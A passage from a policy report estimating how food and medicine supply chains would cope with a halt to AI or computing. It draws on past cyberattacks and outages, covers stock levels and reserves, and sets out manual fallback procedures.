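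Four earlier cases were similar. United Natural Foods (UNFI) is an American wholesaler that supplies more than 30,000 shops and other sites, including the Whole Foods chain. It found intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and took systems offline. In Britain, Marks and Spencer discovered an attack over the Easter weekend of 2025, and the Co-op shut down part of its own network on 30 April. The Swedish chain Coop was affected indirectly in July 2021, when criminals attacked software from the American company Kaseya that a contractor used to manage Coop's tills.

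| Company | Function lost | Time until customers noticed | Manual fallback | Time to recovery | Did rivals fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Heijn, October 2026 | Distribution to shops, online orders | 1 day | In the Netherlands, deliveries without orders | 4 days for shop deliveries, 12 for home deliveries | Mostly |
| UNFI, June 2025 | Electronic ordering and invoicing, some deliveries | About 4 days | Orders taken by hand, limited deliveries | About 3 weeks | Partly, through other wholesalers |
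| Co-op, spring 2025 | Ordering and stock systems | Less than a week | Deliveries by priority, with extra for remote shops | 2 weeks for ordering, longer for shelves | Mostly, but not on some islands |
| Marks and Spencer, spring 2025 | Online orders, some stock systems | About a week for food | Paper records | Several weeks for food, over 6 for online clothing | Yes |
| Coop Sweden, July 2021 | Tills | Next morning | Payment by phone app in some shops | About a week | Mostly, but not where Coop was the only shop |

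Coop Sweden is an unusual case because its shelves were full but its shops could not take payment. Nearly all of its 800 or so shops had to close on the Saturday, and some gave away food that would not keep. A small failure at the checkout, the last step in the supply chain, can therefore stop a retailer's sales. A compute halt could cause such a failure if the tills or the card payment system depended on a data centre. Cash would help only where the tills could still open and look up prices.

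The other four companies switched off some of their own systems to contain an attack. The hackers who attacked the Co-op told the BBC that the company had disconnected before they could lock its computers with ransomware. The shutdown emptied many of its shelves, but the company could restart from clean systems, and its ordering came back in two weeks. Marks and Spencer, where the ransomware did run, took more than six weeks to start selling clothes online again.

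In its accounts, UNFI estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million. It sold about $31.8 billion of goods that year, or $87 million a day, so it lost 4 to 4.6 days of normal sales. If nearly all of the loss came in the three weeks before it restored its core systems, it delivered about 80% of the normal amount on average during that time. This is close to Maersk's figure after NotPetya and within the range given earlier for warehouses that keep their software on site. Deliveries must have been much lower than this in the first few days. Some customers may have stayed away after the systems returned, in which case UNFI delivered more than 80% during the outage.

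These are good outcomes for companies that had lost so much software, but their customers could shop elsewhere. The Co-op receives only about £1 of every £18 that British households spend on groceries, so if it had closed, sales at the other chains would have risen by about 6%. On some Scottish islands, the Co-op was the only large shop, so people had no alternative and the company had to send extra stock. In a compute halt, most towns would be in the same position as those islands. The closest example of rivals having trouble at the same time is from 2024, when Morrisons and Sainsbury's both lost a service from Blue Yonder. Sainsbury's recovered within days.

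If Tesco alone stopped operating and all its customers went to other British chains, sales at those chains would rise by about half. At that rate, with normal deliveries, a shelf stocked with three days' normal sales would be empty in six days. A failure at one company could therefore cause national shortages if the company were large enough and the failure lasted more than a week.

Other retailers would not necessarily cope worse than Albert Heijn once their systems were off. A less automated chain, where shop managers still place some orders themselves, may have more people who remember how to do it. Heijnk believes other retailers must be even more vulnerable because Albert Heijn's systems are among the most advanced in Europe, which may be true of their defences against hackers.

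On the same October weekend, hackers remotely defrosted fridges and freezers at hundreds of French supermarkets. This was sabotage that destroyed food, so it does not show what would happen if logistics software stopped.

### Does food need a computer's approval?

Alzuhair, a Durham researcher, argued in February 2026 that nobody can legally sell or release food without digital approval. Albert Heijn's full warehouses seem to support his argument. He also says that companies have dropped their paper procedures as too costly and stopped training staff to override the software. He concludes that food security depends on authorisation as well as supply.

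He argues that AI makes this worse because the people who work with learned models often cannot explain or challenge the result, so authority moves from staff to software. He wants algorithms that outsiders can audit and regular drills in overriding the systems. He presents his scenario of loaded trucks and frozen release codes as a stress test, not a forecast.

The main objection is that the incidents he cites, including the ransomware attack on JBS and the cyberattacks on American grocery networks, were failures of ordinary IT. The grocery attacks involved online ordering and other systems that companies used long before they used machine learning for forecasting. The same attacks would have stopped the same deliveries if these networks had contained no machine learning. The incidents are evidence that food supply depends on computers, but not that it depends on AI.

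Albert Heijn's experience also counts against the strongest form of the claim. Its distribution centres sent out food without the usual instructions, and customers bought it, but shops received the wrong food. Alzuhair himself notes that some Australian farmers overrode the systems during the JBS attack. That supports his demand for drills, but it also means that digital approval was not always a physical or legal barrier.

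The law is less strict than he suggests, at least for food already inside the country. European food law requires a business to know who supplied each product and which business received it, a rule usually called "one step back, one step forward". Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, and a paper delivery note can satisfy it. The United States plans to go further from July 2028, when companies that handle certain foods, such as leafy greens and soft cheeses, must be able to give regulators a sortable electronic record during an outbreak of food poisoning. Even then, companies will only have to produce the records on request, so they will not need a computer's approval before moving food.

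His argument is stronger at borders and inside large companies. Britain imports a large part of its food, and an importer bringing in meat has to notify the authorities through a government computer system before the meat arrives. A company may also forbid its staff to ship anything without a scan, even where the law would allow it, because it fears having to recall a product it cannot trace. In a compute halt, a government could let port officials accept paper notices, but it would find it harder to persuade food companies to ship without scanning unless it also promised them some protection from liability.

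To find out whether AI adds to the danger, researchers would need cases in which the learned models stop but the records stay available. A supermarket chain could create such a case by switching off the forecasting and prioritising models at a random half of its distribution centres for two weeks, while leaving ordinary software running everywhere. If Alzuhair is right about AI, some food would stay in the affected centres because staff could not or would not release it. If the objection is right, nearly all the food would still go out, with somewhat more waste and a few more gaps on the shelves.

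Companies that have had an outage could also publish why each shipment was late. A missing stock record or a failed login would point to ordinary IT. A shipment delayed because a model had rejected it, or because no employee could make a decision that the model normally makes, would point to AI. Such cases may already exist. For example, some packing plants use machine-learning vision systems to grade fruit, and a plant that had dismissed its human graders could not easily sort a harvest without one. But this problem is narrower than a whole food system being unable to identify its food, and the published accounts of Albert Heijn and the four earlier cases contain no example of it.

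### Food reserves and advice to households

Some countries keep food in reserve. Switzerland requires companies that import or process staples such as grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil to hold enough stock for roughly three to four months of normal consumption. The companies own the food and rotate it through their ordinary business so it does not go stale. A fund financed by import levies pays much of the cost. The government also advises households to keep about a week's food and nine litres of water per person.

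Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency keeps about nine months' supply of grain, and Finnish authorities ask people to be able to manage at home for 72 hours. Sweden ran down its food reserves after the Cold War and is now rebuilding them. In 2025 its government announced money for a grain reserve, beginning in the north. In late 2024 it sent every household a brochure about crisis and war, which advised people to prepare for at least a week without help.

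Grain reserves protect a country against a failed harvest or a blockade, but they would be little use in the first week of an AI halt. Mills and bakeries would still have to turn the grain into bread, which would probably reach the shops through distribution centres that had just lost their software. Switzerland's compulsory stocks include food that needs less processing, such as rice and sugar. However, a company that stores them alongside its ordinary goods may need the same warehouse management system to find them.

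Food at home is more useful because it no longer depends on the software. A household with three days of food could have waited out most of the Albert Heijn disruption without shopping. Swedish advice is to prepare for a week, which would have covered the whole disruption.

A government that expects to order an AI halt at some point should advise households to store extra food long before it does. If it gave the advice when it announced the halt, and every household bought three extra days of food within a week, demand would rise by 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. A product with three days of stock would run out at the end of that week even if every delivery arrived. If every household tried to buy an extra week's food in the same seven days, demand would double and the product would run out in three days. Spread over ten weeks in a quiet year, three extra days of food would add only about 4% to sales.

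The British government has given little publicity to its advice to store food. The deputy prime minister advised people to store three days of food on 22 May 2024, but the government called a general election that same day, as Lang, Neumann and So (2025) point out in *Just in Case*. The government also launched a website called Prepare that year. In the Cabinet Office's 2025 survey, 75% of people had not seen or heard any emergency advice in the previous year, and 51% said their household was slightly prepared or not prepared at all. According to the NAO, a Cabinet Office comparison found British households less prepared than those in several other countries.

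Britain sold off its Cold War food stocks in the 1990s and has not replaced them. The NAO's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) explains that the government classes food as one of 13 sectors of critical national infrastructure but leaves companies to manage their own resilience. Defra leads on the security of supply, the Food Standards Agency on safety, and the Cabinet Office on policy across government. In a compute halt, ministers would therefore depend on a few large retailers to tell them where the food was. Nine retailers account for about 94.5% of British retail food sales, according to Eastern Eye. This concentration makes each failure more serious, but a minister could reach all the main retailers in a single phone call.

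The European Union has also favoured advice over stockpiles of its own. In March 2025 the European Commission called for households to be able to manage for at least 72 hours, and that July it published a strategy to coordinate countries' reserves of essential goods, including food. Each country still decides how much food to hold. The Dutch cabinet was finishing an emergency plan for food when Albert Heijn's shelves emptied. Erkens said the plan covered far more disruptive scenarios than that. For an AI halt, the most useful addition would be a scenario in which Jumbo, Lidl and Aldi cannot see their orders either.

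## Medicine supply

Some medicines, such as insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, have no substitute, whereas shoppers can usually replace one food with another. But most medicines keep for years and patients usually have some at home, so most people would notice an AI halt at the supermarket before the pharmacy. However, some products that hospitals cannot store for long could run short within a day or two of a compute halt.

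### From the factory to the patient

One factory, often in India or China, makes a medicine's active ingredient, and another turns it into tablets. A quality specialist checks the records of each batch before the company sells it. Wholesalers deliver the packs to pharmacies and hospitals, though hospitals often get bulky products such as oxygen directly from the supplier. IFH Köln's *Beschaffung von Apotheken* (2024) reports that German pharmacies also order some medicines directly from manufacturers and that this practice was growing, even though pharmacists were happier with the wholesalers' service.

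A few companies do most of the wholesaling. In the United States, McKesson, Cencora and Cardinal Health distribute more than 90% of medicines. American pharmacies typically get one delivery each working day, while German pharmacies often get several.

| Where the medicine is | Days of cover in Germany | Days of cover in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Six months for many generics under newer contracts with health insurers | No general minimum, often one to three months |
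| Wholesaler | At least two weeks | Three to four weeks |
| Pharmacy | At least one week | About a month |
| Hospital | At least two weeks, longer for some intensive-care medicines | One to two weeks |
| Patient's home | Up to three months after a refill | 30 or 90 days after a refill |

The German figures are legal minimums, except the one for patients' homes, while the American figures are rough averages. McKesson's accounts for the year to March 2025, for example, show about 24 days of stock.

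On these figures, a German patient's medicine would last at least three weeks if the factory stopped, but perhaps only one week if the wholesaler's warehouse stopped. As with food, software failures would do the most harm at the stages of the supply chain closest to the customer.

### Why averages mislead

A pharmacy with an average of one week's stock may be unable to serve everyone for a week without deliveries. Because wholesalers deliver frequently, pharmacies can leave medicines that few people use in the wholesaler's warehouse and order them when needed. Suppose a pharmacy dispenses 200 packs a day and has to order 30 of them specially. If the wholesaler stops, the pharmacy cannot supply those 30 packs even on the first day.

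National averages can also hide shortages that affect patients. Germany's public health insurers paid for more than 63,000 different medicines in 2023, and in October 2024 manufacturers had reported only 735 of them as unavailable. WIdO, the research institute of the AOK group of health insurers, put availability at 98.8% and saw no sign of a threat to supply (*Bisher keine Hinweise auf unsichere Arzneimittelversorgung*). But a patient who takes five medicines, each with a 98.8% chance of being available, has only a 94% chance of getting all five. The percentage also gives a rarely used cream the same weight as a common antibiotic.

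A missing product often has a substitute with the same active ingredient. DeutschesApothekenPortal's *Lieferengpässe* therefore distinguishes a delivery shortage from a supply shortage, when no such substitute exists. The German medicines regulator defines a delivery shortage as an interruption expected to last more than two weeks, or a rise in demand that companies cannot meet. A wholesaler could be offline for ten days without meeting the first part of that definition, even if thousands of patients left pharmacies without their medicine.

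### How quickly patients come to harm

The table gives approximate figures for how long each product keeps, how much is usually in stock, and how soon patients come to harm without it.

| Product | How long it keeps | Typical stock | Time until harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for scans | Hours, or about a week in a generator | Hours to a week | Days to weeks, through late diagnosis |
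| Blood platelets | 5–7 days | 1–3 days | Hours to days |
| Red blood cells | 35 days in Britain | About 6 days nationally | Minutes in severe bleeding |
| Medical oxygen | Indefinitely in cylinders, weeks in a liquid tank | Several days to two weeks | Minutes |
| Intravenous fluids | 1–3 years | One to two weeks in a hospital | Hours to days |
| Insulin | 2–3 years in a fridge, about 4 weeks outside it | Weeks in pharmacies and at home | Hours to days in type 1 diabetes |
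| Ordinary tablets | 2–5 years | Weeks at every step | Days to months |

Radioactive tracers disappear fastest. Technetium-99m, which hospitals use in about four-fifths of nuclear medicine scans, has a half-life of six hours, so only a sixteenth remains after a day. Hospitals extract it from a generator containing molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of 66 hours. A generator that arrives two days late has 60% of its intended strength, and one that arrives a week late has 17%. But each radiopharmacy supplies a fairly small number of hospitals, so its staff could probably take orders by phone.

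A shortage of platelets, which help blood to clot, is a greater danger. Patients with leukaemia may need them every few days, and surgeons need them to treat heavy bleeding. A blood service cannot stockpile a month's supply before a halt because most of it would expire.

Oxygen and fluids keep well but take up a lot of space. Oxygen suppliers often read the level in a hospital's tank remotely and use software to schedule the next tanker. Hospital staff could read the gauge and phone the supplier instead, which would work if the supplier had drivers, diesel and a list of which hospitals were running low.

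In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a North Carolina factory owned by the medical company Baxter. The factory made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in the United States, and at first Baxter sent hospitals only 40% of their usual orders for the most sought-after products. At normal demand, a hospital that bought all its fluids from Baxter and had ten days' stock would have run out in 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 days. If its doctors had cut use by 40%, the stock would have lasted 10 ÷ (0.6 − 0.4), or 50 days. Many hospitals did cut their use, by giving drinks to patients who could swallow and by postponing surgery. A hospital can therefore reduce its demand multiplier below 1 during a shortage, whereas a supermarket's tends to rise above 1 when news of a shortage spreads.

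Insulin is probably the most urgent of the medicines that patients take at home. Someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within a day or so without it. Some tablets are also urgent, such as epilepsy drugs, because missing a few doses can bring on a seizure. Cholesterol drugs are less urgent, since a few missed doses do little harm.

Patients' own supplies give pharmacies some time. Suppose everyone gets 28 days of tablets and collects the next pack with a week left. If pharmacies stopped dispensing, nobody would run out in the first week, but a quarter of patients would have none by the end of the second. People who leave it to the last day would run out immediately. Panic buying is harder with prescription medicines because a pharmacist can refuse to dispense a repeat early. But if everyone due for a refill next week came this week, demand would double.

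### Forecasts, dispensing robots and hospital cabinets

Wholesalers forecast demand to decide how much medicine to buy from manufacturers and where to store it. Some use machine learning for this, but there is no reliable public figure for how many. The simpler methods described for supermarkets should work well for most medicines, since people who take a tablet every day need the same number each month. Learned forecasts are more useful for products whose demand changes with the season, such as flu medicines and antibiotics.

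Pharmacies depend on forecasts even less. Much of their software reorders each pack when it is sold, a classical method that keeps stock at a fixed level. This software would keep running during a machine-learning halt, as would the A-frame picking machines and conveyor belts in the wholesaler's warehouse. Deliveries to pharmacies would probably stay close to normal for weeks.

Some large pharmacy chains have moved part of their dispensing out of their shops. In May 2025 the American chain Walgreens had 11 robotic centres that filled about 16 million prescriptions a month, or roughly 48,000 a day at each centre. Robots count tablets into bottles, then label the bottles and sort them for delivery to shops. The centres handled about 40% of the prescriptions at the shops they served, and Walgreens planned for them to serve more than 5,000 shops by the end of that year.

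Fixed rules can control most of these machines. Cameras that check the tablets may use learned models, and if those were switched off, a pharmacist would have to check each bottle by eye. A machine-learning halt could therefore slow a centre without closing it. In a compute halt the centre might stop, and shop staff would have to count tablets by hand. A shop that normally filled 60 prescriptions and received 40 from the centre would then have to fill all 100, two-thirds more than usual. If overtime let the staff fill 72, they could start with patients who had no tablets left. But the shop might not have the right medicines, because the stock for the 40 prescriptions is at the centre.

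In most American hospitals, nurses take many medicines from locked electronic cabinets on the wards. The nurse logs in and selects a patient, then the cabinet opens the right drawer and records what the nurse removes. The cabinets mainly keep records and do not need machine learning, although the pharmacy may use it to forecast what to stock in them. Many can work for a while without their central server. If they fail completely, pharmacy staff can open them with keys and write down each dose, and a second person must check the count of strong painkillers.

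### When pharmacies could not process prescriptions

In February 2024 a ransomware attack hit Change Healthcare, the largest commercial prescription processor in the United States. Pharmacies still had medicines in stock, but many could not send claims to insurers. An American pharmacy normally sends the claim before handing over the medicine and learns within seconds whether the insurer will pay and how much the patient owes. Without that answer, the patient may have to pay the full price, or the pharmacy may have to risk not being paid.

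Change disconnected its systems on 21 February. The next day, *Cyberattack slows prescription processing at military pharmacies* (Cohen, 2024) reported that American military clinics and hospitals around the world were filling outpatient prescriptions by hand, urgent ones first. Staff at Kadena Air Base in Japan warned of longer waits. McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas could not process new prescriptions. It handed out only those it had already completed and told other patients to ask their doctors to send their prescriptions to another pharmacy.

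Pharmacy claims were largely working again by 7 March, about two weeks after the shutdown. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that month, and 74% reported some direct effect on patient care, including delays in getting insurers' approval for treatment. This figure covers far more than missing medicines, so it cannot be used to estimate how many prescriptions went unfilled.

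Change's failure resembles one part of a compute halt, except that some pharmacies could switch from Change to other claims processors. A machine-learning halt would leave claims processing running. Some insurers may use learned models to look for fraud or check whether a treatment is justified, but they could approve urgent medicines without those checks and review the claims later.

Supplying medicine also comes closer than supplying food to requiring a computer check. Since 2019, pharmacists in the European Union have had to scan the code on most prescription packs and check it against a database, to keep out fakes. If the system fails, the law lets them record the code, dispense the medicine and check it afterwards. The United States has phased in electronic tracing of packs as they pass between companies, with an exception for medical emergencies. These exceptions could allow pharmacists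 and wholesalers to keep supplying patients during an outage, provided they know about them.

### When a wholesaler goes offline

On 28 October 2024, attackers encrypted part of the computer systems at AEP, a wholesaler that supplies more than 6,000 pharmacies, about a third of those in Germany. AEP cut all its external connections and shut down the affected systems, according to heise online's *Cyber attack on pharmaceutical distributor AEP*.

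Reports differ on how much the ransomware attack on AEP affected deliveries. teiss' *Ransomware Attack Disrupts German Pharmaceutical Supplies, Affects Thousands of Pharmacies* describes disrupted supplies and suspended operations, while BeyondMachines' *German pharma wholesaler AEP hit by ransomware attack* reports that AEP said it could still supply medicines and that nobody had reported shortages. AEP's deliveries may have suffered without patients going short, because German pharmacies commonly use more than one wholesaler. According to SC Media's *German pharmaceutical distributor impacted by ransomware*, the Bavarian pharmacists' association said other wholesalers would help.

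The other wholesalers probably had little trouble filling the gap. If AEP supplied a tenth of what its 6,000 customers needed, and all 17,000 German pharmacies were the same size, its rivals would have had to deliver about 4% more. AEP's experience therefore supports having a second supplier, but it doesn't show how long pharmacies would last if both suppliers failed, as they could in a compute halt.

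Phone orders are a slow substitute for automatic ordering. When automatic ordering failed at another German wholesaler, Alliance Healthcare, callers to its hotline heard a message asking them to try again later, according to Apotheke Adhoc's *Störung bei Alliance*. One pharmacist, calling on a Saturday, got through after several attempts. She relied on Alliance for most of the medicines that customers were coming back to collect. AEP has about 200 employees. If 50 of them answered phones and each order took ten minutes, they would need 20 hours to take one order from each of AEP's 6,000 customers. Sending every pharmacy the same set of essential medicines would be quicker, provided warehouse staff could still find the medicines.

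The attack on McKesson in August 2026 could have been much more serious, since the company delivers about a third of all prescriptions in North America. Hackers stole data through a third-party application. Greig (2026) reports in *Pharmaceutical giant McKesson warns of 'service degradation' following cyberattack* that McKesson warned of intermittent service problems but decided against disconnecting its systems as a precaution. The company said it had reasonable assurance that the hackers were gone. The news site Healthcare Dive reported that McKesson's distribution network stayed operational. The theft was still a serious breach of privacy, as the hackers published data that included 6.4 million email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *McKesson Data Breach*.

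AEP and McKesson faced different attacks, so McKesson's choice does not show that AEP should have stayed connected. Ransomware can spread between machines, while the thieves at McKesson seem to have reached only certain applications. But the comparison suggests that patients lose access to medicine when the ordering and warehouse systems stop, whether or not anyone has stolen data.

If McKesson had disconnected its distribution systems and all its customers had turned to other wholesalers, those wholesalers would have had to deliver about 50% more, which they probably could not have done within a week. To prevent misuse, American wholesalers also limit how many opioids and other controlled drugs a pharmacy can order, so a pharmacy that suddenly moved its orders might have reached the limit.

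### How a laboratory failure used up blood

The clearest harm to patients came from the attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several London hospitals. Ransomware hit all its computer systems on 3 June 2024. The hospitals still had blood, but they could no longer test whether a donor's blood was safe for a particular patient (cross-matching). They had to use type O blood, which NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* describes as safe for everyone.

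This put heavy demand on a small group of donors. Type O negative is the safest choice for a patient whose blood type is unknown, but only about 8% of people have it. On 25 July, England had 1.6 days' supply of O negative, which NHS Blood and Transplant's *NHS calls national blood shortage amber alert* (2024) attributed to both the attack and unfilled appointments at donor centres. The target was six days, according to BBC News' *Blood stocks drop to 'unprecedentedly low levels'*. Stocks of all blood types together were 4.3 days, so the average again hid a dangerous shortage.

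The time-to-shortage formula suggests that the daily gap between donations and use may have been small. If stocks of O negative were at the six-day target when the attack began, they fell by 4.4 days' supply in 52 days, so daily use exceeded donations by only about 8% of a normal day's demand. At that rate, the remaining 1.6 days' supply would have lasted another 19 days. Blood services cannot build up large stocks to cover such gaps because red cells expire after 35 days, according to teiss' *NHS hospitals grappling with blood shortage following a ransomware attack on Synnovis*.

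Under the amber alert, hospitals were asked to keep type O blood for essential cases. They could move staff into their laboratories to check every use of it, according to SHOT's *Amber alert declared in England for Group O stocks* (2024), a notice from Britain's transfusion safety scheme. A month later the alert was still in force, although stocks had improved because more people had donated and hospitals had used less blood (NHS Blood and Transplant's *Donors urged to ‘keep up the momentum’ to help sustain blood stocks* (2024)). Stocks were low again the following year, when The Record's *NHS calls for 1 million blood donors as UK stocks remain low* reported that 2% of the population was sustaining the supply. That shortage had more to do with the number of donors than with the attack.

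The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. In 2025 one of them, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

Synnovis lost its records and laboratory systems, so its experience is relevant to a compute halt but has little relevance to losing AI alone. In a compute halt, hospitals across the country might need type O blood on the same day, and the extra demand would be much larger than 8%. Trained staff can cross-match blood by hand with tubes and a centrifuge. A hospital that kept the equipment and practised the method could avoid most of the extra demand, but it would work more slowly and need another way to look up patients' earlier results.

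### How Merck borrowed vaccines from the government

A factory failure takes longer to reach patients. NotPetya, the computer virus that disrupted Maersk in June 2017, also stopped production at the American drug company Merck. Merck could not make enough Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, so it borrowed 1.8 million doses, worth about $240 million, from a government stockpile of children's vaccines. Merck took about 18 months to replace them.

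The loan worked because the government had the right vaccine, the doses had not expired and Merck's customers could still receive deliveries. Merck needed the doses partly because of the attack and partly because it had underestimated demand. For most patients, a few weeks' delay to this vaccine would have done little harm.

A halt would do less damage than NotPetya, because it would leave a factory's data intact. The factory could still have trouble releasing its products, because the quality specialist needs each batch's records to release it. Vaccine production takes months, so an interruption that ruined a batch could cause a shortage long after the software was restored.

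### What medicine reserves can protect

Several European countries require companies to hold extra medicine. French manufacturers must hold at least two months' supply of the most important products. Finland requires three to ten months' supply of many essential medicines, depending on the product. These reserves can protect patients if a factory closes or a ship is delayed. During a compute halt, the medicine would still be in warehouses, but people would have to find it and decide which hospitals needed it most.

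The United States keeps a national stockpile, mainly for pandemics and attacks. In August 2025 President Trump also ordered officials to fill a reserve with six months' supply of the active ingredients for about 26 critical drugs. Ingredients are cheaper to store and often last longer than finished medicines, but a factory must turn them into something patients can take, so they would not help during the first weeks of a halt.

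The European Union has been trying to stop one country's medicine reserves from causing shortages in another. On 25 November 2026, the European Parliament approved the Critical Medicines Act. Tomislav Sokol, the Croatian member who led the Parliament's work on the act, said that some countries hold up to six months' stock and that the act now explicitly forbids this when it leaves others short (Šaravanja, 2026, *Kraj gomilanju zaliha na štetu drugih?*).

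The compromise text agreed in June, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), allows national stock requirements only if they are targeted and proportionate and do not harm other member states. Article 20, which covers these requirements, sets no minimum or maximum number of days of stock. Member states must tell one another about their rules, and the European Medicines Agency must run a digital platform that lists them. The act applies to medicines on an EU list of critical products, which builds on a 2024 list of 276.

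An EU country that runs short of a medicine can ask others for help through a voluntary scheme. If nobody offers enough, EU officials can recommend that governments relax their stock requirements so that companies can send the medicine where patients need it. The scheme has existed informally since 2023. A wider reform of medicines law, which enters into force on 23 December 2026, gives it a new legal basis (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). Most of the reform applies only from December 2028 (Europa Press, *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría*, 2026). It will also let countries require companies to supply enough medicine for their patients (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026). These rules should help with long shortages but would be too slow for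 a hospital that runs out within days.

Radioactive tracers decay in storage, so no reserve can protect their supply. Platelets are nearly as hard to stockpile. The Dutch armed forces have frozen them for use abroad, but civilian hospitals depend almost entirely on fresh ones. Stocks of red cells can cover a gap of several days if donors keep giving blood. For these products, a government preparing for a halt would need to protect the whole route from donor or reactor to hospital, including the laboratory, the phone lines and the driver's fuel.

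Larger tanks can make a hospital's oxygen last longer, and some hospitals can make their own oxygen if they have electricity. Fluids, insulin and tablets are easier to store, but a reserve, such as a month's insulin in a central warehouse, helps only if it is close enough to reach patients when they need it.

Patients can hold some of the reserve themselves. As with food at home, they would need to build it up gradually, well before a halt. Pharmacies could supply an extra week of most tablets, but would have to leave out medicines that are already scarce and those that are dangerous to keep at home, such as strong opioids.

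## Working by hand, restarting, and the terms of a halt order

If a halt outlasts the stock in shops, pharmacies and filling stations, people have to do some of the software's work themselves. How well they manage depends on what they prepared, and partly on what the government's order allows.

### Six steps for working by hand

Companies rarely publish their manual procedures, but the outages described so far suggest six steps, which a company would take roughly in the order shown. It would probably need only the first two in a machine-learning halt, but might need all six within a day in a compute halt.

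| Step | People | Information saved beforehand | Communication | Authority | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the last plan | A few planners | Latest forecasts, stock targets and truck routes | Almost none | Head of operations | Promotions and seasonal goods |
| Repeat recent orders | Planners, shop managers | Two weeks of orders for each shop | A daily call from each shop | Permission to ship without a new order | Fresh food |
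| Cut the product range | Buyers, pharmacists | List of essential products and substitutes | One message to shops and suppliers | Head of buying | Special diets, rarely used products |
| Give suppliers fixed delivery slots | Dock supervisors | Timetable, phone numbers | Calls when a truck is late | Agreement with suppliers and hauliers | Small suppliers that share trucks |
| Pick from paper lists | Extra pickers and clerks | Locations, batch numbers, expiry dates | Radios or runners in the building | Permission to ship without scanning | Accuracy of the stock list |
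| Limit purchases | Cashiers, security staff | List of limits | Signs in shops | Shop manager or government | Enforcement |

Someone has to freeze the plan within hours, because automatic orders often run overnight, and software that finds no new forecast may treat expected demand as zero and order nothing. In a compute halt, the company also needs a copy of the plan on paper or on a laptop.

Repeated orders work better if shops can correct them. A British distribution centre supplies about 94 supermarkets on average. If each one phones for ten minutes a day, the calls take nearly 16 hours in total, which two people can handle. To keep the calls that short, shops would have to report only exceptions, such as having no eggs or far too many bananas.

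Carrying fewer products makes every other step easier. The manager in the earlier example needed almost eleven hours to go through 3,900 products, but could go through 400 in just over an hour. Discount chains such as Aldi manage with around 2,000 products, and the American restaurant chain Waffle House keeps short emergency menus for when it loses power or water. A medicine wholesaler has less freedom to cut products, because a rarely used drug may have no substitute, but it can stop delivering non-medical goods such as shampoo.

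Fixed delivery slots save phone calls. If a dairy's truck always comes at 5am, nobody has to call unless it is late. A distribution centre with 20 loading docks, open 16 hours a day, can unload about 430 trucks daily if each takes 45 minutes. Booking them one by one, at three minutes a call, would take more than 21 hours of phone time a day.

Warehouse workers can pick goods using a printed list of storage bins. A list of 40,000 bins fills 800 pages at 50 lines a page, and an office printer can produce it in half an hour unless the printer depends on a cloud service. Warehouses that use robotic grids or automated cranes have no manual mode, so the shops they supply would need goods from elsewhere.

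Shops can announce purchase limits in minutes, but cashiers have to enforce them, and customers can get around them by going to another shop. Rival chains that agree on limits or share trucks may also break competition law. In March 2020 the British government relaxed its competition law so that supermarkets could share stock data, depots and delivery vans. A government could draft a similar waiver before any halt.

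### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Manual methods depend on other systems, as many companies found on 12 and 13 November 2026. On the evening of 11 November, New York time, Microsoft's network automatically moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and video-call service, to servers that also carry Outlook email. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, an unrelated fault had already removed nearly 14% of those servers' capacity. The extra load triggered a bug that Microsoft had introduced in July, and servers began to run out of memory.

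Automatic systems then sent each failed server's traffic to a healthy one, which hit the same bug. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers behind Outlook were not responding, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). Microsoft recognised the problem on the morning of 12 November and began rolling out a fix about 15 hours later. The outage affected 74 countries.

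Food orders seem to have largely continued during the outage. Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft outage hits global food and drink*, quoted a senior source at a large British fresh food supplier, who imagined that many companies send orders through their own systems instead of by email. He expected difficulty in "communicating on anything around them". The supermarket Asda said its shops were operating normally and it had no supply problems, although new customers could not register online. Both comments were made during the outage, so they do not rule out late deliveries afterwards.

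Medicine depended more on email. British pharmacies could not open their health service accounts, which made it harder to contact doctors (Marshall 2026, *Pharmacies around the country affected by Microsoft outage*). Ambulance services also reported problems, and many health services asked patients to get in touch by other means (Lowden and Pye 2026, *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*). In Ireland, doctors and pharmacists were advised to use paper prescriptions (Murphy 2026, *Global tech attack crashes services in Donegal*). The outage was not an attack, despite that headline. Paper forms help only if pharmacists know they may accept them, and the Irish health service agreed the alternative arrangements with medical organisations (Cunningham 2026, *HSE, Cork councils and State services hit by global Microsoft outage*).

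Most of the six steps also begin with a message. In October, Albert Heijn reportedly emailed its suppliers to arrange delivery slots. A company that tried the same on 12 November might have reached nobody. Staff can also lose access to their own files, such as last week's orders. Best (2026) warns in *What the Microsoft outage reveals about digital ID and supply chain risk* that consumer goods companies have centralised their log-ins, so a failure on one platform can stop both communication and operations.

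A public relations agency quoted by Robinson recommended dedicated phone lines for customers, and Slack and WhatsApp for staff. Those apps worked because other companies' data centres were still running, which might not be true in a compute halt. Companies that ran Microsoft's email software on their own machines were unaffected, according to *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026). That is a good reason to keep one messaging system in the building, along with a printed list of phone numbers.

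Like a halt, the outage hit companies everywhere on the same day. But it did not affect their stock records or ordering software, so it disrupted only a small part of what a compute halt would stop. It also disrupted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which made it a brief and partial model withdrawal, though the food supplier was worried about email and Teams.

### Whether people still know how

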